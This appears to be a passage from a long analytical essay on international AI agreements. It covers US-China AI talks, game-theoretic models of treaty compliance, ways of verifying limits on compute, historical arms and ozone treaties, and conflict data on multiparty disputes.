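| Attitude to limits | Trump wants to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and says China agrees | Xi wants AI development to stay under human control |
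| Wider role | No link to global rules | An "important pathway" for global governance |

The phrase about preventing misuse comes from Foreign Minister Wang Yi's summary of the visit in Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The White House did not list it among the leaders' agreements. Trump gave differing impressions of the talks. In an account carried by the Chinese service of Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, he said that AI concerned humanity's future and that the two countries should cooperate more. According to Al Bayan, he told reporters at the White House that China wanted to stop American progress and that the leaders had not spent much time on AI.

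Each government's version suits its domestic audience. Trump can tell Americans that he renamed the technology and conceded nothing. Xi can present China as a responsible power and an equal of the United States, without adopting an American slogan. If the two sides had insisted on a single name and explanation, one leader would have had to give way in public over something with no effect on safety. The operative sentences match closely. Both governments promise an exchange of views and a channel for incidents, so the difference in names has not yet produced different duties.

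The 1979 communiqué establishing diplomatic relations between the United States and China is worded differently in English and Chinese. In the English text, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, while the Chinese text uses a word that usually means "recognise". The difference helped the two governments reach an agreement, because neither could have explained the other's version to its own public, but they still argue about what the United States accepted.

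Officials could quarrel over the names if they ever have to act on them. Washington now uses "super intelligence" for AI of any kind, but the word usually means AI far beyond human ability. Suppose a Chinese company's agents break into an American hospital's computers and nobody in Beijing calls Washington. American officials would say that China had ignored an SI incident. Chinese officials could reply that no superintelligence, in the usual sense, was involved. They could also say that "AI incident" covered only systems out of their developer's control, and that someone had directed these agents.

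The vagueness that made the agreement politically easy to sign also weakens whatever protection audience costs might give it. Neither public has heard a precise promise, so neither leader would face much backlash at home for letting the channel lapse.

When only two governments read an agreement differently, their officials can still fix the problem privately. Each side could keep its own name for the agreement, and together they could list the events that require a call, such as a model copying itself outside its developer's control or an agent entering a power grid. In a forum of 193 states with six official languages, many more governments would have their own interpretation to defend. A vague title would still be harmless, but almost every country that ratified a vague duty would probably understand it differently.

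## What keeps many parties to an agreement once it is signed

A government that has ratified a limit on AI training can still break it secretly or withdraw openly, and no international police force can stop it. The limit therefore lasts only if each member expects to gain more by keeping it than by breaking it, which depends on how soon the other members would discover a breach and what they would do in response.

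### A model of restraint

Suppose that each of n states decides every year whether to restrain its AI developers. A state that does so gives up c and brings every state, itself included, a benefit of b. If b < c < nb, no state gains by restraining its developers alone, but every state gains if they all do. This is the prisoners' dilemma with n players.

When every state complies, each gets nb − c a year. A state that cheats while the others comply gets (n − 1)b that year. Suppose that one breach ends cooperation for good, so everyone gets nothing from the next year on. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Complying for ever is then worth (nb − c)/(1 − δ). A state complies if this is at least (n − 1)b, which means that

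δ ≥ (c − b)/((n − 1)b).

If b = 2 and c = 5, three states each get 1 a year by complying, and one that cheats gets 4 once, so each must give the next year's payoff a weight of at least 0.75 for the deal to hold. Ten states each get 15 a year, and one that cheats gets 18 once, so a weight of 0.17 is enough. Cheating brings an extra 3 in the year of the breach in both cases, but the cheating state then loses 15 a year in the larger group and only 1 a year in the smaller one. In this model, a larger membership by itself makes the deal easier to keep.

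A "year" here stands for the time the others take to notice a breach and respond. A government that weights next year's payoff at 0.9 weights a payoff three years away at only 0.73. It would keep the three-state agreement if the others could catch a breach within two years, but not if they needed three.

### Why members leave anyway

The threat to end cooperation is the weak point because carrying it out hurts the states that punish. If one of the ten states cheats, the other nine still get 13 each a year by carrying on without it (18 in benefits, minus 5), and each would lose that 13 if they ended cooperation. They therefore have good reason to overlook the breach, and a state that expects them to do so has little to fear from cheating.

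Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) studies treaties that have to survive without outside enforcement. In one of its two models, states choose whether to join, knowing how the members will then behave. With the numbers above, members restrain themselves whenever doing so makes them better off as a group. One state's restraint gives k members a total benefit of kb, so they restrain themselves if kb is at least c. Three members would do so, since their total benefit of 6 is more than 5, but two would not, since theirs is only 4.

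A member of the full group of ten gets 15 by staying. If it leaves, the other nine will still comply, because that remains best for them, and the one that left will get 18 without complying itself. So it leaves, and each of the remaining nine can then reason the same way.

| Members | What each gets by staying | What one would get by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 18 |
| 9 | 13 | 16 |
| 6 | 7 | 10 |
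| 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

Members stop leaving once only three remain. If one of those three left, the other two would give up and the leaver would get nothing. No outsider wants to rejoin either, since a fourth member would get 3 and an outsider already gets 6. The three members therefore gain 1 each and the seven free-riders gain 6 each, for a total of 45, compared with 150 under full membership.

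The size of the stable group depends on the problem. In this example it is the smallest whole number that is at least c/b. If restraint cost 19 instead of 5, all ten would stay, because if any one left, the rest would give up. But each would gain only 1 from the agreement. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) analysed a prisoners' dilemma with constant costs and benefits like this one and found that, depending on the problem, full cooperation can fail among three countries or hold among 200.

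Members can make their threat more believable by shortening the punishment. Suppose the ten states would suspend their agreement for one year after a breach and then resume it. The states doing the punishing would lose one year's benefits instead of all future benefits. A cheating state would gain 3 and lose 15 the following year, so a weight of 0.2 on the future is enough to deter it, only slightly more than the 0.17 needed when the punishment is permanent. Three states would have to suspend cooperation for at least four years, because each stands to lose only 1 a year and the losses must outweigh a gain of 3.

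### Mistaken alarms

So far we have assumed that every accusation is correct. Suppose instead that monitors wrongly accuse each innocent state with probability 0.02 a year, independently of the others. With n innocent states, the chance of at least one false accusation in a year is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| States | At least one false accusation in a year | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 33% |
| 10 | 18% | 87% |
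| 20 | 33% | 98% |

If a single accusation ended cooperation for good, an agreement between two honest states would last about 25 years on average, and one among twenty honest states about three. The larger group is more likely to end its agreement by mistake and would also lose more if it did. Its yearly risk of collapse would fall to the pair's 4% only if each state's chance of being wrongly accused were about 0.2% a year.

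States can lower the risk of a false accusation by acting only when two separate checks both indicate a breach. If each check wrongly flags a state 2% of the time and their errors are independent, both do so 0.04% of the time, and the yearly risk that at least one of twenty states is wrongly accused falls to 0.8%. However, this rule also misses more real breaches. If each check catches 90% of them, both catch only 81%. The errors may also not be independent, because one unusual but innocent computing job could set off both checks.

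Members can also respond to an alarm in steps, first asking for an explanation, then sending inspectors, and only then suspending benefits. This protects innocent states but gives guilty ones time. It also requires inspectors whom both sides accept, and the parties to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty no longer had any when they accused each other of violations.

### What inspectors could check

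Verification for AI therefore has to catch breaches quickly and accuse very few innocent states, without exposing each country's models and data to its rivals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed survey of the options, divides the work into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared data centres are doing what their operators claim, and make sure that nobody is running large undeclared ones.

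The survey proposes six largely independent layers of checks:

- security features built into the chips, which could record what the chips did
- taps on the network cables between chips
- external sensors, such as power meters
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

Any layer could verify compliance by itself if fully implemented, and several together would provide the corroboration that a large membership needs. The three layers that rely on people could start fairly soon, but their success depends on how many staff know of a breach and how loyal those staff are. Baker and colleagues judge that the three that rely on hardware will probably remain possible to get around until engineers make substantial progress on open problems.

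Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more optimistic about timing. They think governments could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years with a serious effort. One of their schemes would install single-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and build another data centre that all sides had inspected and trusted.

A trusted facility of this kind could rerun a sample of an operator's declared work and compare the results. The engineering firm Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, describes a pilot of this method that it is building on one rack of Nvidia chips, which is far smaller than a cluster of 100,000 chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record a cluster's traffic in a way both parties could trust. The gateway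 would provide evidence only about known clusters, and finding secret ones would require other methods.

Power meters are attractive because inspectors can fit them to existing buildings and need not trust the operator's equipment. During training, thousands of chips compute and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a method for finding that rhythm. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Against the best concealment they found, it still detected at least 87% of runs from a day of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The tests used simulated power data, and other work with a similar rhythm also triggers the alarm.

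Even a 0.1% false-alarm rate is high for a treaty. If inspectors tested one compliant data centre every day and the errors were independent, they would have a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. With 100 such data centres, they would average more than 36 false alarms a year. Inspectors could use power-meter readings to decide which building to visit, but no government should abandon an agreement because of one reading.

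Undeclared sites are the harder problem. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) asked how small a data centre would have to be for outsiders to miss it. They measured size as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power use | What can be seen from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant, unusual for so small a building |
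| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A container with ordinary air conditioning |

The largest of these sites are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them. The evidence for this is thin, since it rests on one public analysis of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may do better. If a state tries to hide its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They note that Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

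New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. If inspectors tracked every chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. That search gets harder with each year that chips go untracked.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025) would require owners to switch off known chips if inspectors cannot be confident about what the chips are doing, and inspectors would keep checking that they stay off. This spares governments from deciding what an ambiguous reading means, but an innocent owner can lose the use of its chips because inspectors are uncertain. The draft would also monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, about 600 times smaller than the sites that outsiders can reliably find.

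### Time to respond

Detecting a violation is useful only if it leaves the other parties time to act. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both keep adding computing power during the pause, so the later the follower secretly resumed development, the faster it would catch up. Catching up would take 12 months if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumed after a year and 5.7 months if it resumed after two years.

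With less time, each side must monitor the other more intensively, which costs more. In Gan's main example, after month 18.9 the necessary monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to the two countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to month 31.8, while doubling it rules the pause out from the start. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts. But the problem would arise in any long pause during which chips keep accumulating, and members could ease it by also limiting the supply of new chips.

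The example also shows that even a low chance of detection may be enough to deter cheating. A 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time makes it unattractive, because a country that gets caught is back in a damaging race. But a government that tried it anyway would succeed 68% of the time, and other states would probably not accept those odds if success meant an uncontrolled superintelligence.

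### How many states could break a limit

In the model of n states, each state's restraint does some good whatever the others do. This assumption does not fit a cap on frontier training, because a single defector that built a dangerous model could undo everything the others' restraint had achieved.

Suppose that each state still loses 5 by restraining itself, but gains 20 only if every state able to build such a model complies. Free-riding no longer works, because a state that defects loses the benefit too. But each state now has to trust the others, and should comply only if it thinks there is at least a 25% chance that all of them will. If it gives each of them an independent 90% chance of complying, whether it should comply depends on how many others there are.

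| States able to defect | Chance that all the others comply | Does restraint pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | Yes |
| 10 | 39% | Yes |
| 20 | 14% | No |

If defecting while the others comply also brought a lead worth 10, a state would need to be at least 50% sure that the others would comply, and ten states would already be too many. States that cannot train a frontier model do not affect this calculation, whether or not they sign. An agreement with 150 signatories could be as secure as one with two if only two of the 150 were able to break it. Verification here has to reassure members that the others are complying, and the threat of punishment matters less.

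This is the better model for a cap on the most capable systems, and today there is fairly good reason for hope under it because so few states can train them. There is less reason for hope as training gets cheaper. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point to better algorithms, which achieve more with less computing power, and to methods that let several small data centres work together.

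If a dangerous model needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today and better methods cut the requirement by two-thirds each year, about 3,700 would be enough after three years. Satellites cannot reliably find a site that small, and many more governments and companies could afford one. Smaller data centres are also much more common. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

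Members could keep lowering the threshold, which would mean inspecting far more sites, or they could try to slow the research that makes training cheaper. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways of checking limits on research. Inspectors would probably find these limits harder to check than limits on chips, since a new algorithm can fit in a short document or in a researcher's head.

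Whether governments defect also depends on how dangerous they believe AI is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms that would both lose all future profits in a disaster. If the risk is low enough, the firms always race. At intermediate risk, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. If the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, so they can hold back without outside enforcement. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while.

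Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In the terms used above, a severe danger raises b above c, and each state then restrains itself out of self-interest. But a government that considers the warnings exaggerated will race even if the true risk is high, so shared evidence about risk could help sustain an agreement as much as inspections.

### Bargaining over a deal that will last

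*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) uses a single model to show that patience helps states keep an agreement but also makes them slower to reach one. In the model, two states first hold out over which of two deals to adopt, each hoping the other will give in. They then have to keep the deal in a repeated prisoners' dilemma.

An agreement is easier to keep if the states care about the future, detect cheating quickly, gain little from cheating and would suffer without a deal. But the more they care about the future, the more reason they have to hold out for better terms, because the later benefits of those terms matter more to them. Suppose two states must choose between two deals, each of which splits the benefits 60–40 in favour of a different side, and that going without a deal does each state harm equal to 10% of the benefits a year. If they do not settle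 at once, Fearon's formula gives an average delay of four years when they discount the future by 5% a year, and eight years when they discount it by 2.5%.

One reason to avoid presenting an AI limit as permanent is that governments might accept disappointing terms sooner if they expected to renegotiate in three years. But a short agreement also gives them less to lose by cheating near its end.

Fearon adds that states have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they do not expect anyone to keep. That could explain the slow progress on limits to frontier training, since no one can yet verify such limits well. Another, simpler possibility is that Washington does not want them.

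His model also implies that, between states of similar power, lopsided agreements are harder to keep, because the state with the smaller share is more tempted to break the deal. The naval treaties between the world wars illustrate this. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their total tonnage of battleships and similar large warships in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. They scrapped dozens of ships, some of them half-built, and for more than a decade the agreement prevented a race in the most expensive weapons of the time.

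The Washington treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies shifted their competition to cruisers. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to solve this. In London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not accept those limits. AI developers could respond to a partial limit in the same way. If governments capped only the computing power used in a model's initial training, companies could use more in later training or run the model for longer.

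Japan and Italy cheated by building cruisers heavier than the 10,000 tons allowed, and no inspectors checked the ships' weight. But the treaties collapsed because Japan openly gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave. Many of its naval officers had resented the ratio from the start, and in 1930 a nationalist had shot the prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, after he accepted the London terms. Japan demanded equality with the United States and Britain, and when they refused, it walked out of a further conference in January 1936.

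The Washington treaty's terms let notice from any one member end it for all five, and Japan's notice did so at the end of 1936. This was close to the permanent punishment in the simple model, but it did not deter Japan, because its leaders had come to believe they would do better without limits. They were badly wrong. American shipyards could build far more than Japan's, and in 1940 Congress approved a 70% expansion of the US fleet.

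A freeze on frontier AI at present levels would resemble the naval ratio, because it would hold China to second place. China might accept that while it is short of advanced chips and leave once it can make its own. Scheduled reviews of the terms would give it a reason to stay, though the United States would then have to agree to a smaller lead. The naval powers also had time to react to a withdrawal, because the treaty required two years' notice and a battleship took several years to build. Two years is a very long time in AI, and rivals cannot see and count models as they could battleships.

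### Making membership worth keeping

Japan lost little by leaving except the limits on its rivals. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions and payments gave its members more to lose.

In the earlier example of ten states with b = 2 and c = 5, we assume that each member's trade measures cost an outsider 0.7 and, for simplicity, cost the member nothing.

| Members already in | What one more state gets by joining | What it gets by staying out |
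|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 9 | 15 | 11.7 |

Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that trade sanctions turn the decision to join a treaty into a coordination problem, in which each state wants to join if enough others do. If the critical number is five, outsiders still prefer to free-ride when there are three or four members. Once there are five, every remaining state does better to join, and nobody then wants to leave. Such a treaty can succeed completely or stay stuck with a few members, so its drafters need a way to get past the critical number.

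The Montreal Protocol's drafters delayed its start until at least 11 states that together used two-thirds of the controlled chemicals had ratified it. It came into force in 1989. Members then stopped buying the chemicals from non-members and later extended the restrictions to exports and to some products, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed outside risked losing its suppliers and customers.

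Trade measures have to be credible, since they usually hurt the members too. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that severe measures may lack both credibility and legitimacy. Refusing to sell chips to states that leave an AI agreement would also take time to hurt them, because they would keep the chips they already have until those became outdated. Cutting off access to computing power or models that run in another country would work at once, but only against states that depend on them.

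In 1990 the parties promised $160 million for the first three years of the fund that helped bring in China and India, and another $80 million if those two joined, which they did in 1991 and 1992. Barrett argues that such payments shifted the enforcement problem. Rich countries could be relied on to cut their own emissions, but the parties still had to make them keep paying poor countries to cut theirs. An AI agreement that offered poorer states chips or computing power would face the same problem each time the donors drew up a budget.

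The Montreal Protocol has also survived a serious breach. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, had been rising for about five years, although countries reported almost no production. Using air samples from South Korea and Japan, scientists traced roughly half or more of the increase to eastern China. The other members did not retaliate. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen again.

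A rule that ended cooperation after one breach would have destroyed the treaty over what some factories did, possibly without their government's knowledge. The members could be patient because a few years of extra emissions delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. The evidence was also hard to dispute, since CFC-11 spreads through the air and any country can measure it. A secret training run could do its harm within months, and it leaves little trace outside the building except heat and electricity use.

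## What conflict data show about multiparty disputes over policy, not territory

A government that suspects a secret training run but cannot prove it may turn to threats. As far as is publicly known, no dispute over AI has gone that far, but political scientists have recorded more than 2,000 occasions since 1816 on which states threatened or used force over other matters. In those data, disputes among three or more states became wars about three times as often as disputes between two. Disputes over policy became wars less often than disputes over land.

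### How the data count disputes and parties

Most of the evidence comes from the Correlates of War project, which the political scientist J. David Singer founded at the University of Michigan in 1963. Its coders record a militarized interstate dispute when one state explicitly threatens another with force, displays force (for instance by mobilising troops) or uses it. They rate each state's most serious action as 2 for a threat, 3 for a display, 4 for a use of force and 5 for war, which requires at least 1,000 battle deaths. The data exclude disputes in which no state threatens, displays or uses force, however bitter they are.

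Coders also record what each state seeking to change the status quo demanded. A territorial dispute is about who owns land, a regime dispute is about who governs, and a policy dispute is about what another state does. Gallop gives Iran's nuclear programme as an example of a policy dispute, and a demand that a country stop training a certain kind of AI model would also count as one.

The coders classify disputes by what officials publicly claimed before any war began. They put the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 under "other", for example, because Prussia's stated concern was a royal succession. A government that wanted to hold back a rival's economy could likewise claim to be worried about AI safety, and the data would record the stated reason.

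The number of states in a dispute is hard to record correctly because other states may join once war begins. Suppose that 100 disputes each begin with two states, ten become wars, and a third state later joins five of those wars. Researchers who count every participant will find five multiparty disputes, all of which ended in war, and 95 two-party disputes, of which about 5% did. The third states will appear to have made war more likely, although they joined only after it began. A fair test has to count only the states that were in the dispute before war broke out.

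### What happened when a third state was already involved

In *Multiparty Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816–1992*, Petersen, Vasquez and Wang (2004) rebuilt the data to allow such a test. They compared the date each state entered a dispute with the date war began, and left out states that joined after the first day of fighting. They also dropped disputes with no recorded demand for change and a few with conflicting codes. That left 1,663 disputes, 260 of them with more than two states.

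| Which states count as parties | Multiparty disputes that became wars | Two-party disputes that became wars | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that ever took part | 42 of 270 (15.6%) | 49 of 1,393 (3.5%) | 4.4 |
| Only those present before the war | 32 of 260 (12.3%) | 59 of 1,403 (4.2%) | 2.9 |

The ratios and the war counts in the second row are calculated from figures that Petersen and colleagues report. Ten of the wars began between two states and grew later. Moving them to the right column cuts the ratio by a third, but the remaining gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the disputes were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 1.9 to 4.4. The political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds, using other data and a shorter period, found rates of 12.5% and 5.2%, a ratio of 2.4.

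Petersen and colleagues next asked whether territory explained the difference. They estimated the probability of war with a statistical model that accounts for both the number of states and the issue in dispute.

| Issue | Two states | More than two states |
|---|---|---|
| Not territory | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Territory | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Multiparty disputes over territory were therefore more likely to lead to war than multiparty disputes in general. The number of states and territory each had an effect when the model controlled for the other. Disputes among more than two states were about three times as likely to lead to war as those between two, whether or not territory was at stake, and territory more than doubled the probability whatever the number of states. Because territorial disputes started from a higher risk, the tripling added 14 percentage points to their risk and 6 to that of other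 disputes.

The top row of the table combines policy disputes with disputes over regimes and "other" matters. Of the multiparty disputes over policy alone, 8.2% became wars, compared with 12.3% of all multiparty disputes. This difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. About eleven in twelve policy disputes therefore stopped short of war, even after states had started threatening each other and at least three were involved.

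The model is also poor at predicting whether any single dispute will become a war. Only 91 of the 1,663 disputes did, so predicting peace every time would be correct in 94.5% of cases, the same share that the model classifies correctly.

Gallop finds a larger difference in a later edition of the same data. About 15% of disputes with more than two states ended in war, compared with about 10% of those with exactly three and 2% of those with two, so multiparty disputes were roughly seven times as likely to end in war as two-state ones. That ratio is probably too high, because Gallop does not say whether he left out states that joined after the fighting began, and his 15% is close to what Petersen and colleagues obtained when they ignored entry dates. The risk may rise with each further participant, since the rate is lower for exactly three states, but large wars are also the most likely to include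 late joiners.

### Why land is more dangerous than policy

In *Territorial Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816-1992*, Vasquez and Henehan (2001) compared disputes over territory, policy and regime, using three samples from the same dispute data. Territorial disputes were more likely to end in war than the others, and policy disputes were less likely to do so than the average dispute. They repeated the comparison for the periods before and after the end of the Second World War, and for disputes between two major powers, two minor powers or one of each. Regime disputes had a higher risk of war only among two-party disputes between minor powers or in the period after 1945.

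This agrees with the later study but does not independently confirm it, because John Vasquez worked on both and the underlying disputes are largely the same. Douglas Gibler's *What They Fight For* also shows that the territory category is broad enough to include clashes over fishing rights and the pursuit of rebels across uncontested borders. If those clashes are less dangerous than fights over ownership, the real gap in danger between ownership and policy disputes is wider than the published gap between territory and policy.

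In the data, multiparty disputes over land were more than twice as likely to become wars as those over policy. This conflicts with Gallop's model, in which three states find it harder to agree on a common policy than to divide land. One possible reason is that real land is harder to divide than the model assumes. A border fortress or a holy city cannot easily be shared, and land that strengthens its owner makes later promises harder to trust, a commitment problem that Gallop deliberately left out of the model.

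Gallop's model also implies that if the trouble with many parties comes mainly from the difficulty of agreeing on one policy for all, an additional party should raise the risk more in policy disputes than in territorial ones. Petersen and colleagues tested this by letting the effect of extra parties vary with the issue, and they found no significant difference. With only 32 multiparty wars in the sample, they could have missed a moderate one. Still, the risk roughly tripled for both kinds of issue, which suggests that something other than Gallop's mechanism accounts for much of the association.

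### Alliances and the size of wars

Alliances may help explain why some wars involve more than two states. In *Alliances as a Necessary Condition of Multiparty Wars*, Vasquez and Rundlett (2016) studied wars between 1816 and 2007 and concluded that alliances are a "virtual necessary condition", meaning that a war hardly ever spreads beyond two states unless alliances exist beforehand. This pattern is stronger for larger wars.

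Peace Science Digest's *Are Alliances a Prerequisite for Multiparty War?* reports the researchers' figures and adds its own argument against NATO. Alliances preceded 91% of the 35 multiparty wars and 58% of the 55 two-party wars. Old rivalries preceded only two-thirds of the multiparty wars, and 60% of the states in those wars shared a border with another participant.

About 32 of the 64 wars preceded by an alliance had more than two participants, compared with three of the 26 without one. An alliance made a war much more likely to be large, but far from certain to be.

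These counts include only wars that happened, not disputes that an alliance kept peaceful, so they cannot show whether alliances make war more or less likely. They do show that the number of parties in a conflict depends on commitments that states made earlier, often for reasons unrelated to the issue in dispute.

### Whether more parties cause more war

Petersen and colleagues, like Gallop and Cunningham (on civil wars), expected disputes with many parties to be dangerous because it is harder to find an agreement that suits everyone. The association could also have other explanations, and most of them would mean that the true effect is smaller than a tripling.

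Multiparty disputes may become wars more often because dangerous disputes attract more states. Suppose the number of parties has no effect, and that 20% of serious disputes and 2% of minor ones become wars. If 57% of multiparty disputes and 12% of two-party disputes were serious, the rates of war would be 12.3% and 4.2%, matching the data. A smaller imbalance would explain only part of the gap. If only 30% of multiparty disputes were serious, 7.4% of them would become wars, and about five of the eight percentage points between the two kinds of dispute would still need another explanation.

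Some evidence suggests that this kind of selection occurs. Corbetta and Dixon (2005), in *Danger Beyond Dyads*, checked a sample of one-day disputes between states that had no other dispute, and found that no outsider had intervened in any of them. A dispute that drags on gives outsiders time to join and the original two states time to go to war. Nobody has measured each dispute's initial seriousness well enough to remove this problem, so its size is unknown.

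Allies may also join because they see a war coming. This too inflates the effect, since the approaching war brings in the third state. Petersen and colleagues partly tested for it by requiring the third state to have been present at least three, and then five, days before the war. Only four disputes lost their multiparty status under the three-day rule and seven under the five-day rule, and the results hardly changed, so last-minute joiners do not explain the pattern. But a government can often see a war coming weeks ahead, and the five-day rule does not exclude an ally that mobilises a month early.

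The standard data also leave out many third parties. Corbetta and Dixon counted 1,809 occasions between 1946 and 2001 on which an outside state or organisation took one side in a dispute. About 71% of these interventions were diplomatic, such as a statement of support, 23% were military and 6% were economic. The standard data contain only 355 military interventions for the same era. A dispute still counts as two-party in these data if a third state argued over it and imposed sanctions but never threatened force.

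The effect of these hidden parties on the estimate depends on how often their disputes became wars. Suppose that 400 of the 1,403 two-party disputes actually involved a third state, and that they became wars at the ordinary two-party rate. Reclassifying them would lower the multiparty rate to 7.4% and the ratio to about 1.8. If 10% of them became wars, the ratio would rise to almost 6. The lower ratio seems more plausible, because a state that only makes statements is probably facing a less dangerous dispute. If a third state keeps the peace just by being ready to join, as in some of Gallop's cases, the data will often record a peaceful two-state dispute or no dispute at all.

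Corbetta and Dixon suggest that a partisan outsider may also calm a dispute by evening the balance between two opponents until both prefer to negotiate. If some outsiders reduce the risk of war and others increase it, the average effect understates the harm done by the second group, and the data do not separate the two groups.

Researchers can create a further distortion by splitting a many-state event into pairs. If nine disputes between two states end peacefully and a tenth is a war with five states on each side, one dispute in ten is a war. But if researchers divide each dispute into pairs of opponents, the war becomes 25 pairs, and 25 of the 34 pairs, or 74%, are at war. Poast (2010), in *(Mis)Using Dyadic Data to Analyze Multilateral Events*, simulated events that involve several states at once and found that analysing them as pairs produces substantial bias. Erikson, Pinto and Rader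 (2014), in *Dyadic Analysis in International Relations*, add that treating the pairs as independent makes estimates look far more precise than they are. Later scholars have therefore retested older findings. Ausderan (2018), in *Reassessing the democratic advantage in interstate wars using k-adic datasets*, for instance, used data that keep each war whole to re-run studies of whether democracies win more wars.

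Petersen and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by counting each dispute once, whatever its size. The disputes in their data are still not fully independent, because the same rivals appear repeatedly. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) alone had 54 militarized disputes after 1945, by Corbetta and Dixon's count. This repetition makes the range around the ratio of 2.9 wider than 1.9 to 4.4, but it does not push the ratio in a predictable direction.

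These problems make the tripling more credible as an upper estimate than as the likely effect of adding a state. A dispute in which three governments have already threatened force is a bad sign even if the third state's involvement had little effect. But a government deciding whether to bring a third state into talks needs to know what that state's presence would change, and these data offer little evidence on that.

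### Claims that states mostly settle by talking

The dispute data cannot show how often states argue over something for years without threatening anyone. The Issue Correlates of War project was designed to measure this. Its researchers start from a claim one government makes against another, then record attempts to settle it and any resort to force. Two of its data sets cover the use of rivers and the sea, where states complain about pollution, dams, fishing and navigation. These complaints resemble a dispute over AI more than a contest for land does, because one state objects to what another does.

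| | River claims | Maritime claims |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, 1900–2001 | The Americas, Western Europe and the Middle East | The Americas and Europe |
| Pairs of states in conflict | 82, over 36 rivers | 143, over 87 zones |
| Average length of a claim | 9 years | 23 years |
| Attempts at peaceful settlement | 190 | 496 |
| Militarized disputes | 19 | 95 |

Most states with river or maritime claims negotiated repeatedly, with waits in between. States tried to settle river claims peacefully ten times for every time they militarized one. For maritime claims, the ratio was about five to one. A pair of states with an open river claim had a militarized dispute roughly once in 40 years, and a pair with an open maritime claim once in 34. The counts come from the ICOW Project's *The ICOW River Claims Data Set* and *The ICOW Maritime Claims Data Set*, and the average times between disputes are calculated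 from them.

The project counts pairs of states, so three states quarrelling over one river can appear three times. Poast warns against this practice, and it gives rivers with many claimants more weight. In the Middle East, 11 rivers account for 47 of the 82 pairs.

Owsiak and Mitchell (2017) found that states mostly handle land claims between themselves or send them to arbitration. For river claims, they prefer non-binding outside help, such as mediation. For maritime claims, they use the most formal methods, which are multilateral talks and legal proceedings. Two neighbours can draw a land border alone, but fishing rules affect every fleet that uses the zone. A limit on frontier AI is more like the fishing rules because it would also affect many parties.

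Hensel, Mitchell and Sowers, in *Conflict management of riparian disputes*, found that institutions set up for a particular river reduced military conflict over it and made peaceful attempts to settle disputes more effective. Water scarcity made states more likely both to threaten force and to accept outside help. A sharper danger from AI might have both effects too.

States have also successfully divided a shared resource at sea. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state can claim an exclusive economic zone, in which it controls fishing and other resources up to 200 nautical miles from its shore. Nemeth, Mitchell and colleagues studied maritime claims in the Americas and Europe. They found that declared zones helped states reach agreement in two-party talks, and that membership of the convention prevented new claims. Allowances of computing power for each country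 would work on a similar principle, though using that power can endanger other countries in a way that fishing in one's own zone does not.

*International institutions and compliance with agreements*, by Mitchell and Hensel, found that states comply with settlements more often when an international institution took part than when some other third party did. The advantage was greatest for binding methods, such as a court ruling. Part of it may come from selection, because a government that agrees to obey a court may already intend to comply.

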